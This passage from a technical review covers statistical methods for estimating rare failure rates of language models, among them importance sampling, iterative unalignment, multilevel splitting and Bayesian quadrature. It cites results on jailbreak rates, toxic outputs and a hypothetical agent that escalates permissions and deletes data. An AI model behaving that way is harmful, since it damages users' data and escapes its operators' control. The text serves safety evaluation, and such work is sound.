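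When prompts exist only as a stock of examples, the evaluator has no formula for D(x) to tilt but can still filter the stock with the flag. If the flag fires on one input in 10,000, finding 10,000 flagged inputs takes 100 million flag evaluations. Even if each evaluation uses only 0.1% of the compute of a run, the filtering uses as much compute as 100,000 runs.

### 10,000 runs on flagged inputs and 90,000 on the rest

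Stratified sampling is a simple form of importance sampling in which the evaluator divides the inputs into groups and fixes the number of runs in each. To estimate the overall failure probability, the evaluator multiplies each group's share of all inputs, W, by the fraction of its runs that fail, then adds the results. The variance of this estimate is the sum over the groups of W² × q(1 − q)/n, where q is the group's true failure rate and n is its number of runs.

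Suppose the evaluator uses 10,000 of the 100,000 runs on flagged inputs. About 900 of them fail. Multiplying the failure rate of 0.09 by the flag's firing rate of 10⁻⁴ gives 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The 95% interval for the flagged inputs' contribution runs from 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.6 × 10⁻⁶, which does not include the true total of 10⁻⁵.

The other 90,000 runs are used to estimate the remaining 10⁻⁶. Unflagged inputs fail only once in a million, so 91% of the time these runs contain no failure, and the total estimate is about 9.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 10% too low. If one unflagged input does fail, it adds 1/90,000, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The average over all possible outcomes is exactly 10⁻⁵, so the estimator is unbiased even though it is usually 10% low.

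The point estimate has a relative standard error of 33%, compared with 100% for plain sampling, so plain sampling would need about nine times as many runs to match it. But the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 15% of the time, because most repetitions contain no unflagged failure.

An evaluator who sees no unflagged failures can instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of 3/90,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, for the unflagged part. Adding the flagged part's upper limit gives about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, though the sum of two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence. This total is no better than the upper limit from plain sampling, which after 100,000 runs is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ with no failures and 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with one. The data don't rule out that the flag misses most failures, so tightening the upper limit would require separate evidence about the flag's recall.

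Moving runs between the groups can lower the relative error only from 33.5% to 32.5%, because unflagged failures cause more than 99% of the variance. The variance is lowest when each group's share of the runs is proportional to W√(q(1 − q)), which here means about 2,800 flagged runs and 97,200 unflagged ones.

With the best split, each run can be worth at most about 1/(1 − recall) plain runs. The table compares this with the control variate for several flags at p = 10⁻⁵. The comparison excludes the compute used by the flags.

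| Recall | Precision | Plain runs per run, control variate | Plain runs per run, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.01 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.995 | 0.995 | 100 | 199 |

A control variate needs both high recall and high precision, while stratification depends almost entirely on recall. Cutting precision tenfold, from 0.09 to 0.009, reduces the gain from stratification only from 9.5 to 8.3. An evaluator should therefore set the flag's threshold lower for stratified sampling than for a control variate and accept more false alarms.

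### Mixing the proposal with the original distribution

A learned proposal can give some failures so little probability that their weights become very large. The standard protection is a defensive mixture, in which the evaluator draws from D with probability λ and from Q otherwise. The probability of drawing x is then at least λD(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance is at most p/(λn), so even with a useless Q, the estimate is about as precise as plain sampling with λn runs.

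*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without such protection. A standard Gaussian variable "fails" when it exceeds 4. Fitting a Gaussian proposal to the failures gives a mean of 4.23 and a variance of 0.047, which looks like an excellent match. But the proposal's tail falls off much faster than the original's, so a value of 6 would have a weight of about 1.5 million. The variance of the estimate is infinite, as it is for any Gaussian proposal here with a variance below half the original's. The estimate would usually look fine, since values above 5.5 make up only 0.06% of the failures. In a harder problem, the neglected tail could contain a much larger share of the failures.

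Lorek and colleagues instead stop any Gaussian in the proposal from becoming too narrow. They compared this with a defensive mixture on a two-dimensional problem with a failure probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, using 100,000 runs per estimate. The mixture, with λ = 0.1, had a relative error of 7.5%. A similar proposal that used the width limit in place of the mixture had an error of 1.8%, and their full method, which first searches for the failure regions in stages, had an error of 0.7%. Plain sampling would have had an error of about 144%. They caution that neither finite variance nor a wide enough proposal guarantees stable estimates for a given number of runs, and that their search can miss failure regions.

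A defensive mixture limits the damage from a missed region, but the sample may still be unlikely to include a failure from that region. Suppose the evaluator in the running example draws from D for 10% of the runs and from flagged inputs for the rest. The 10,000 draws from D have a 1% chance of including an unflagged failure, so the estimate is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ in 99% of repetitions. In the remaining 1%, an unflagged failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the true rate.

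### When the weights reveal a missed region

Evaluators often check a proposal by its effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². This equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight dominates. When estimating a failure probability, the relevant weights are those of the failures.

In the example with 10,000 flagged runs, a flagged failure has a weight of 0.001 and an unflagged failure has a weight of 1.11. In 91% of repetitions, all 900 or so failures are flagged and have identical weights, so their effective sample size is also about 900. If one unflagged input fails as well, the effective sample size of the 901 failures drops to about 3. With unlimited runs, the ratio of effective sample size to number of failures would settle at about 1%. This diagnostic ratio is therefore 100% in exactly the repetitions where the estimate is too low and its interval too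 narrow.

The evaluator notices a poorly covered region only when one of its failures is sampled. The estimate then jumps and the effective sample size drops sharply. Discarding the failure as an outlier would bias the estimate. It is better to add similar inputs to the proposal and start the estimate again with new runs.

If Q cannot reach a region, no failure from that region will appear in the sample. The only sign of the gap is a lower average weight over all runs, whether or not they fail, which should be 1 if Q covers everything in D. A proposal restricted to flagged inputs has an average weight of 10⁻⁴, which is easy to notice. But a proposal that excludes only one input in a million lowers the average by one part in a million, which is too little to detect in any realistic sample. When p is 10⁻⁶ or less, those excluded inputs could still contain most of the failures.

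Yang and colleagues explain that better formulas for the observed weights cannot solve this problem, because although one can write χ² as an average over draws from the proposal, the largest contributions come from failures that the proposal rarely draws. The estimate of χ² is therefore least reliable when coverage is worst. An unseen way of failing can make the true χ² arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size remains high.

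### Learning which inputs fail

The evaluator can also learn a proposal from the failures found so far. In the cross-entropy method, each round draws inputs from the current proposal, runs the system, and shifts the proposal towards the inputs that failed, weighting each failure by D(x)/Q(x). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied this to school mathematics problems that language models almost always get right. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy.)

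The experiments used nine problems, each turned into a template with slots for names and numbers that gave about 100,000 versions. The models tested were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered a problem several times, and a run counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly miscalculated 35 × 43. In another, 82% of gpt-oss's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A proposal that chooses the value of each slot independently could therefore find most of the failures. Kim and colleagues updated the proposal over ten rounds, then mixed in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution.

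To get an equally narrow 99% interval, the method needed anywhere from as many runs as plain sampling to 156 times fewer, including the runs used for learning. The largest saving was for Gemini on the multiplication template with 16 votes per problem. With four votes, the saving on that template was only about 6%, because more of the failures were random slips, which did not cluster on particular inputs. With 16 votes, taking half the draws from the original distribution reduced the factor from 156 to 83.

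The precise estimates also separated models with nearly identical scores. On one template, the failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. These rates, a few in 10,000, are well above the five-nines level. The method needs to find some failures by nearly plain sampling before it can adjust the proposal, so a round that finds none leaves the proposal unchanged. Kim and colleagues excluded model-template combinations with too few failures.

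The reported savings also depend on a check that evaluators could not normally make, because they would not know the failure rate. Kim and colleagues knew the reference rate because they had generated 16 to 40 answers to every version of every problem in advance, and they simulated new runs by resampling those answers. They repeated each estimate 100 times and reported only settings in which 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the reference rate. This excluded settings whose intervals were too narrow, perhaps because the proposal had missed some failures.

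### Making rare outputs common in a copy of the model

For a fixed prompt, the rare event is an unusual sequence of sampled tokens, so the proposal has to be another way of generating text. Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, trains a slightly altered copy of the model to use as the proposal. The copy generates the outputs, and each output's weight is the product, over its tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the copy's.

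Small differences build up in this product. If the copy gives each token in a 50-token output half its original probability, the weight is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Training therefore raises a surrogate score to make the failure more likely, while penalising the copy for departing from the original's probabilities at each step. The penalty automatically becomes stronger when the effective sample size falls below a target. After training, a fresh set of outputs provides the estimate.

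Recall matters more than precision for the surrogate score too, so the score does not have to identify failures exactly. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score could reward any attempt to delete data. Attempts without the permissions waste samples, but the score still covers every true failure. A score that rewarded only one kind of deletion command could leave other kinds with enormous weights, and the penalty would not restore their probability. Iterative unalignment needs only the score, whereas an earlier activation-steering method by Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to get started.

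Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. In most of the tests, the event was that a chosen token appeared somewhere in 10 to 50 generated tokens. The researchers could compute accurate reference values for these events, at rates as low as 10⁻⁹, by adding up the probabilities that the token first appears at each position. They then measured how many outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference.

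For 50-token outputs from GPT-2, estimating rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ took about 1,100 outputs with iterative unalignment and 92 million with plain sampling. Training the copy used another 38,400 outputs, but even with training included, the method took about 950 times less compute than plain sampling. On 10-token outputs, Gemma-2 required about four times as many outputs as GPT-2 (1,445 and 349), so larger models may need more outputs.

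The advantage was smaller when the event required three different tokens. When the tokens had to appear in a set order, the method reduced the number of outputs by a factor of 12 to 2,090. Including training, however, it used more compute than plain sampling when the event's rate was 10⁻⁴, and 35 times less when the rate was 10⁻⁶. When the tokens could appear in any order, the best overall saving was a factor of 11, because the copy had to cover every possible order, which made its weights less even.

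All of these events came with a score closely tied to the failure, and none was a realistic harm. If a model could express a harmful plan in many ways, an evaluator would have to devise a score that covers them all, and would have no reference value for checking whether it did.

### Adding a surrogate and a residual

Importance sampling and control variates can also be used together. Renganathan and Booth use the same runs to train a surrogate (a low-compute model fitted to the results) and to build the proposal. Their method repeats four steps.

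1. Fit a Gaussian process, a flexible curve-fitting model that also reports its own uncertainty, to all the runs so far.
2. Use it to predict the probability of failure for ten million inputs from D, and form a smooth proposal concentrated where that probability is high.
3. Mix this proposal with D, reducing D's share slowly enough that the search never stops exploring.
4. Run the system on a small batch from the mixture.

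The estimate uses every run, weighted by the average of all the proposals used along the way. Renganathan and Booth then split the failure probability exactly into two parts. If g(x) is 1 when the surrogate predicts failure and 0 otherwise,

p = E[g] + E[f − g],

where E is the average over D. A very large number of surrogate evaluations gives the first part, and the expensive runs give the residual. Both parts use importance sampling.

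With N runs and M surrogate evaluations, this split changes the variance of the weighted failure count. The reduction is

(1/N − 1/M) × V + (2/N) × C,

where V is the variance of the weighted surrogate verdict wg and C is its covariance with the weighted residual w(f − g). False alarms make C negative, because g is 1 and the residual is −1. If there are too many, the split increases the variance, as a control variate with β = 1 can.

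Chaudhuri and Willcox describe more general schemes that add control variates to multifidelity importance sampling. The schemes apply the usual correction to the weighted quantities wf and wg, using runs drawn from Q and the β that minimises the variance. The split is the case β = 1. Because failures are common under a good proposal, wf and wg can be much more strongly correlated than f and g are under D. On several computational mechanics problems, one such scheme improved the variance reduction by up to 50% over multifidelity importance sampling alone.

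In the running example, a control variate would add almost nothing. After stratification, the flag has the same value for every input in a group, so it cannot explain any of the remaining variation. A finer score could predict which flagged inputs fail, but the flagged group accounts for less than 1% of the variance. To help much, the control variate would have to predict the failures that the flag missed.

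Renganathan and Booth report accurate estimates from very few runs. Fewer than 100 runs were enough for a steel shaft with five uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. On a two-dimensional test function with four separate failure regions, the five initial runs missed three, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. For that function, the weighted count of failures alone was consistently too low, while the split estimate was accurate.

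However, the residual correction cannot explain this accuracy. Renganathan and Booth calculate it from the same runs that trained the surrogate, and the fitted curve passes exactly through all of them. As with any control variate that fits its own runs exactly, the correction is zero, so the estimate is just the surrogate's failure rate, including any bias. Their proof that the estimate is unbiased does not account for this reuse. The results show that the surrogate was very accurate on smooth functions of two to five continuous inputs, which are much easier to fit than a language model's response to text.

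Measuring the residual properly takes runs that were not used to fit the surrogate. The evaluator could stop the search, hold the surrogate and the proposal fixed, and draw new runs, or use cross-fitting as with an ordinary control variate. This would take more than 100 runs, but the correction could then include a failure region missing from the surrogate.

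## Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

The evaluator has to fit an importance-sampling proposal to failures, or to a score that closely tracks them. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, the first round of runs will usually contain no failures. Splitting avoids this problem by dividing the path to failure into milestones. The evaluator estimates the probability of reaching each milestone from the one before, then multiplies these probabilities. Six steps with a probability of 1/10 each give 10⁻⁶, and with 1,000 runs per step, about 100 will pass each step.

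In the earlier example of three conditions that each hold on one input in a million, multiplying was valid only if the conditions were independent. Splitting needs no such assumption, because each factor is conditional on every earlier milestone:

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ).

Here F is failure and F₁ to Fₘ are the milestones. The product is exact if every failure passes every milestone. The hard part is getting enough runs that have reached a milestone, so splitting copies the few that have.

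### Score, discard, copy, refresh, multiply

The structural approximation enters as a score that measures how close a run has come to failure. Adaptive multilevel splitting then works as follows:

1. Draw n samples and score them.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them exceed, such as the top tenth.
3. Discard the samples below the level.
4. Copy the survivors until there are n samples again.
5. Refresh the copies so that they differ from each other but stay above the level.
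6. Repeat until the level reaches the failure threshold, then multiply the surviving fractions, including the fraction of the last population that fails.

The method is adaptive because it sets the levels from the scores as it goes. The evaluator can refresh a copy in two ways. If a run unfolds over time, the evaluator can keep its history up to the point where it crossed the level and continue from there with new random numbers. For a language model, this means keeping the start of an answer and sampling a new ending. If the sample is a fixed input, the evaluator makes small random changes to it and rejects any that take it below the level. Engineers call this second version subset simulation.

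Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, give the usual formula for its squared relative error, which is the sum over the steps of

(1 − Pₖ)/(nPₖ) × (1 + γₖ).

Pₖ is the probability of passing step k, and γₖ measures how much the samples at that step resemble each other. In the ideal case, where every γₖ is zero, six steps with probability 1/10 and 10,000 samples each give a relative error of 7.3%. Plain sampling would need about 185 million runs to reach the same error, compared with about 60,000 when the failure is split into steps. A failure ten times rarer needs only one more step.

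In practice, the copies are not independent. Two answers with the same opening tend to end similarly, and an input is still close to the original after a few small changes. If γₖ is 3 at every step after the first, the relative error in the example rises from 7.3% to 14%. The formula also assumes that samples grown from different survivors are unrelated, but after several rounds of copying, many may descend from the same early sample.

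### What a poor score costs

For runs that unfold over time, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of copies, provided the algorithm handles tied scores correctly and every failure scores above the final level. The ideal score is the probability that a run will fail from its current state, and a worse score increases the variance.

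If the running example's flag were the only milestone, the estimate would leave out every failure that the flag misses. An evaluator can prevent this by giving every failing run the highest score, even if the approximation rated it harmless. As with stratified sampling, the estimate is then right on average but usually too low.

A misleading score can also steer the copies away from the main route to failure. Kinnear and DiazDelaO demonstrate this with a function that an earlier author designed to mislead subset simulation. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are independent standard Gaussians, and the system fails if x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5. About 99% of failures involve x₁ reaching 4. But the score at first rises steeply with x₂ and barely responds to x₁ until x₁ exceeds 3.5, so nearly all the early survivors have a high x₂.

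The true failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 500 samples per level, 77 of 100 repetitions never reached the main failure region. The x₂ route has a probability of only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so an estimate based on it alone is about 100 times too low. The other 23 repetitions tended to overestimate. The overall mean was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, so they must have averaged about three times the true value. Almost no repetition came close to the true value. The error formula uses only the samples a repetition found, so it would not show that the repetition had missed the main region.

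Larger populations of samples and larger random changes make the search less likely to miss a route to failure, but an evaluator cannot know in advance how large either needs to be. Kinnear and DiazDelaO instead divide the input space into regions during the search and keep the best samples in each, so that the search can continue in a region even if its early samples are worse than those elsewhere.

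Bréhier and colleagues suggest checking the estimate by repeating it with different scores. Each score gives an unbiased estimate, so the averages must agree after enough repetitions. With too few, the confidence intervals from different scores may not even overlap, which specialists call apparent bias. Disagreement therefore shows that at least one score is missing something, such as a route to the failure. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two scores can miss the same route.

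### Copying promising partial answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a form of splitting from molecular simulation to estimate r(x), the chance that one fixed prompt produces a failure. The original model generates every token, so the method doesn't require training an altered copy. At several checkpoints, the method pauses generation, sorts the partial answers into groups (bins), and gives each bin about the same number of continuations.

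Suppose there are 1,000 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.001. Ten fall into a bin that looks dangerous, and the other 990 fall into an ordinary bin. The method redraws 500 answers from each bin and splits the bin's original weight equally among them. Each dangerous answer then weighs 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and each ordinary one weighs 0.99/500 = 0.00198. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail. Redrawing preserves each bin's weight and draws answers within a bin in proportion to their weights, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins.

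Weighted Ensemble continues some of the answers that score below a level, whereas the basic algorithm discards them all. It keeps fewer of these low-scoring answers and gives each a larger weight, so a failure can still appear even if the score did not predict it.

The variance has two parts, one from sampling new tokens and one from redrawing. A bin with total weight W and m redrawn answers adds W²V/m to the redrawing part, where V is the variance within the bin of an answer's chance of ending in failure. Good bins therefore group answers with similar chances of failure, but the score does not have to estimate those chances accurately.

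The harm classifier's score for the text so far is not very informative when an answer has only just begun, so Liu and colleagues first cluster the partial answers by the model's internal activations, then switch to the classifier's score at a later checkpoint. They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, with toxic endings as the failure. For one prompt, the reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each estimate used 14,336 samples.

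| How the method formed bins | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Plain samples per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then classifier score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Classifier score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |

All three versions are unbiased, but two were less efficient than plain sampling. Even the best version tested had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. It mainly replaced zeros with positive estimates. Plain sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84% of the time. Two competing importance-sampling methods, one from Angell and colleagues, had standard deviations of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, also worse than the 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from plain sampling.

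Liu and colleagues report that the mean estimates from the best versions came within 1% to 4% of the reference, but the test could not detect errors that small. The reference comes from about a million plain samples. At this failure rate, that many samples would yield about 13 failures, which gives the reference a standard error of 28%.

Another test applied Weighted Ensemble to harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per estimate. The estimates for three reported categories were 2.2%, 3.2% and 0.31%, compared with reference rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. These estimates were better than those from the importance-sampling methods, but such failures are not very rare. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the story test, plain sampling would have been about as precise in the first category and more precise in the second. Weighted Ensemble had a clear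 advantage only in the 0.25% category, and that comparison is based on five repetitions.

Splitting also produces samples that remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of one toxic event, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples. The reference rate rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the activation-based versions of Weighted Ensemble stayed within about 2% of the new reference rate, while the importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the original event. Reusing samples this way would help an evaluator whose harm policy is still changing.

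### Failure rates across a fleet of users

*SCARCE* applies subset simulation to a population of users, or fleet, in which a fraction η attack the model and the rest are harmless. The method scores each answer by its position along one direction in the hidden states of Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Subset simulation then estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold, and the precision-over-recall correction described earlier converts this frequency into a jailbreak rate.

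An automated attacker that rewrites its requests over 20 turns succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. The fleet's failure rate is assumed to be this success rate multiplied by η, the fraction of users who are attackers. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the failure rate is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the bootstrap intervals around the reference rates extended about 28% in each direction, so the test is too imprecise to show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%.

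This problem is also easier than the small rates suggest, because the rates are small only after multiplying by η. If attacks succeed 10% of the time, an evaluator can measure that rate with a relative standard error of 10% from 900 attacks, then multiply by the same η. The precision-over-recall correction already requires labelled attacks of this kind. The formula treats failures among harmless users as negligible, but if they occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁴, they would double a fleet rate of 10⁻⁴.

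The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of score. A score based on distance from known jailbreaks had worked well on images of handwritten digits, but its average error on language-model jailbreaks was 57%. Its estimates stayed at about 0.7 times the reference when the sample grew from 20,000 to 500,000. In a large fleet, even if only a tiny share of harmless answers exceed the threshold, they can outnumber the attacks that do. At η = 10⁻³, the estimate doubles if a harmless answer is just a thousandth as likely as an attacker's answer to exceed the threshold. When the attack method changed, the old correction gave about 0.6 times the target rate, and bringing the estimate within 3% required new labels.

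*SCARCE* offers a guarantee that allows the evaluator to stop at any level. It concerns the ratio

M = estimated probability so far / true probability so far,

which starts at 1. Suppose that the estimate of each step is, on average, no higher than that step's true probability. Then the expected next value of M is never above its current value, which makes M a supermartingale. A gambler's fortune in a fair or unfavourable game behaves the same way. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With 95% confidence, then, the estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability.

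This puts a lower limit on the failure rate, but a safety evaluator usually needs an upper limit, which this argument cannot provide. An estimate of 10⁻⁴ implies a true rate of at least 5 × 10⁻⁶, but the true rate could be far higher than the estimate. Even an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy the inequality. *SCARCE* at one point mistakenly describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound.

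The condition on each step is also slightly too strong. The method sets each intermediate level so that exactly a tenth of the samples pass, and records the step as 0.1. About half the time, the true probability of exceeding that level is a little below 0.1, which violates the condition. With 20,000 independent samples the discrepancy is typically about 2%, which is small compared with a factor of 20. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers the probability of exceeding the score threshold, and extends to real jailbreaks only if the precision and recall are correct.

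### Splitting in a fitted activation distribution

Weighted Ensemble relies on the randomness of the model's output. If the model always gives its top-ranked token, the only randomness is in the prompt, and small random changes to text are hard to design. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by applying subset simulation to activations, which are continuous. Their method, GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting), estimates the same one-token probabilities as quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), on the same three small transformers.

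The evaluator first runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the activations just before the final layer. GA-AMLS then whitens these activations and models each coordinate as an independent Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. The score is the failure margin, so the target token wins when the score reaches zero.

Splitting then uses 2,000 activation vectors. At each level the top 40% survive and are copied, so reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The method refreshes the copies with 900 small random moves, each nudged towards regions where the fitted distribution is denser. It rejects moves that fall below the level and accepts or rejects the others by a rule that preserves the fitted distribution.

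QLD also treats parts of the activations as independent, but it recombines parts that the model produced. GA-AMLS replaces the real activations with a formula, so even with unlimited samples it would converge to the failure probability under that formula. Some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text.

The choice of fit can greatly affect the accuracy of the estimates. Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens with random hexadecimal inputs and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. These made up 92% of estimates with a Gaussian fit, 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with the default five, and 0% with three. Letting the coordinates share a heavy tail also removed the remaining failure at five degrees of freedom. The choice made little difference on two other input distributions.

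GA-AMLS also uses far more compute than QLD. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for the importance-sampling methods.

### Why the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu compared the methods with their own loss function, the shifted-power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = q.

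The integral adds up the error between the truth and the estimate, and gives more weight to errors at smaller probabilities. A larger α strengthens this weighting, which penalises underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite for an estimate of zero. The factor in front makes a given relative error cost about the same however rare the failure is. With ε = 0 and α = 2, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Ignoring ε, some typical losses are:

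| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

GA-AMLS is less biased than QLD, which tends to overestimate, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some extreme underestimates. At α = 2, a single estimate that is 1,000 times too low costs as much as 168 estimates that are 1,000 times too high. The average losses over the eight input distributions reflect this:

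| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

The near tie on the two-layer model at α = 1.5 comes from the hexadecimal inputs. Without them, GA-AMLS would average 19 and QLD 52. The advantage of GA-AMLS is also mostly limited to the rarest tokens. On the two larger models, QLD had the lower loss for tokens with probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The QLD results are better than Wu and Hilton's because Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the public code.

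QLD leads at α = 2 because its upward bias protects it from underestimates, which this loss penalizes most, so its lead does not mean that it measures failure rates more accurately. An evaluator who knew that GA-AMLS was occasionally 1,000 times too low could get similar protection by raising its estimates, but would need cases with known answers to choose how much to raise them.

### Sampling the model or a fitted stand-in

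All three methods use splitting, but they apply it to different distributions, and this determines what their guarantees cover.

| Method | What it samples | Where the approximation enters | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble | The model's own answers to one prompt | The choice of which partial answers to copy | An unbiased estimate of the model's failure rate on that prompt |
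| *SCARCE* | A constructed fleet, represented by classifier hidden states | The score, and the event that stands in for a jailbreak | A limit on overestimating the stand-in event |
| GA-AMLS | A Student-t distribution fitted to activations | The distribution itself | An unbiased estimate under the fitted distribution, if the random moves mix perfectly |

Weighted Ensemble uses the real distribution with an approximate score, so a bad score adds variance, which the evaluator can in principle detect and reduce with more repetitions. GA-AMLS takes its score from the model's real final layer but approximates the distribution. If that approximation fits badly, it adds bias that the evaluator cannot detect by repetition.

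Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets. Within each combination of model and input distribution, the typical spread between runs on the same token was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.3, but the errors varied across tokens by 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The random moves also appeared to mix well, even in runs whose estimates were far too low. An interval based on the spread between runs would therefore be much too narrow. A more revealing check is to change the fitted distribution, for example from five degrees of freedom to three or ten, and see how far the estimate moves.

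## Inferring the failure probability with Bayesian quadrature

Repeating an estimate shows how much it varies by chance, but not how far the approximation behind it may be from the truth. Bayesian quadrature is meant to include both in one stated uncertainty. It is part of probabilistic numerics, a field that uses probability distributions to describe the unknown results of computations. In quadrature, the unknown result is an average over inputs, such as the failure probability p. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes what seems plausible before any runs, and updates it on the runs to get a posterior distribution.

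*Maximum likelihood estimation and uncertainty quantification for Gaussian process approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) traces Bayesian quadrature to a 1972 paper by Larkin. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan, who developed it further, argued in 1987 that plain sampling is unsound because it ignores which inputs produced the results. If the same input comes up twice, plain sampling counts its result twice, although a second run of a deterministic system adds no information. *Bayesian Monte Carlo* (Ghahramani and Rasmussen, 2002) showed that the Bayesian approach beat any classical importance sampling method on a simple problem, but warned that it might do less well in very high dimensions.

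### A probability distribution over functions

The usual prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The evaluator specifies a prior mean, which is a first guess at the function, and a kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs.

A structural approximation g can serve as the prior mean. The kernel then describes how large the error f − g is likely to be, and how strongly an error on one input suggests a similar error on another. After n runs, the average of f over the input distribution has a Gaussian posterior with

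mean = E[g] + zᵀC⁻¹(f − g),

variance = v − zᵀC⁻¹z.

In these formulas, f − g is the list of errors observed in the runs, and C is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the inputs that were run. The list z contains each of those inputs' average covariance with an input drawn from the stated distribution, and v is the average covariance between two such draws.

Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, all equally likely. The kernel gives the error a variance of 1 on each input, a covariance of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.36 between A and C. Before any runs, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.82. The evaluator runs B and finds that g was too low by 0.3. The average covariance with B is (0.6 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.73, so the estimate rises by 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.22, and the standard deviation falls to 0.38. Running A instead would have lowered it only to 0.50, because the error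 on A has a lower covariance with the error on C than the error on B does.

This resembles a control variate with β = 1, except that the kernel determines the runs' weights and the evaluator can choose the inputs in any way. Bayesian quadrature uses the approximation's value wherever the runs are uninformative under the kernel, so an error in g can remain in the estimate.

The formula for the variance does not contain f, so if the error on B had been 3 instead of 0.3, the standard deviation would still have been 0.38. Karvonen and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because two very different functions get equally wide intervals if the evaluator runs the same inputs on both. With a fixed kernel, an evaluator who saw 50 failures in 1,000 runs would report the same uncertainty as one who saw none on the same inputs.

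### Several approximations of increasing accuracy

Sometimes the evaluator has a series of approximations, each more accurate than the last but slower to compute. Li, Giles and colleagues (2022), in *Multilevel Bayesian Quadrature*, write the full system as the crudest approximation plus corrections, each the difference between one level and the next. They fit a separate Gaussian process to the crudest level and to each correction, then add the posterior means and, assuming the corrections are independent, the variances. The later corrections are usually small, so most of the runs can use the faster levels. Each level needs its own fitted scale, because a shared one would hide how small the later corrections are.

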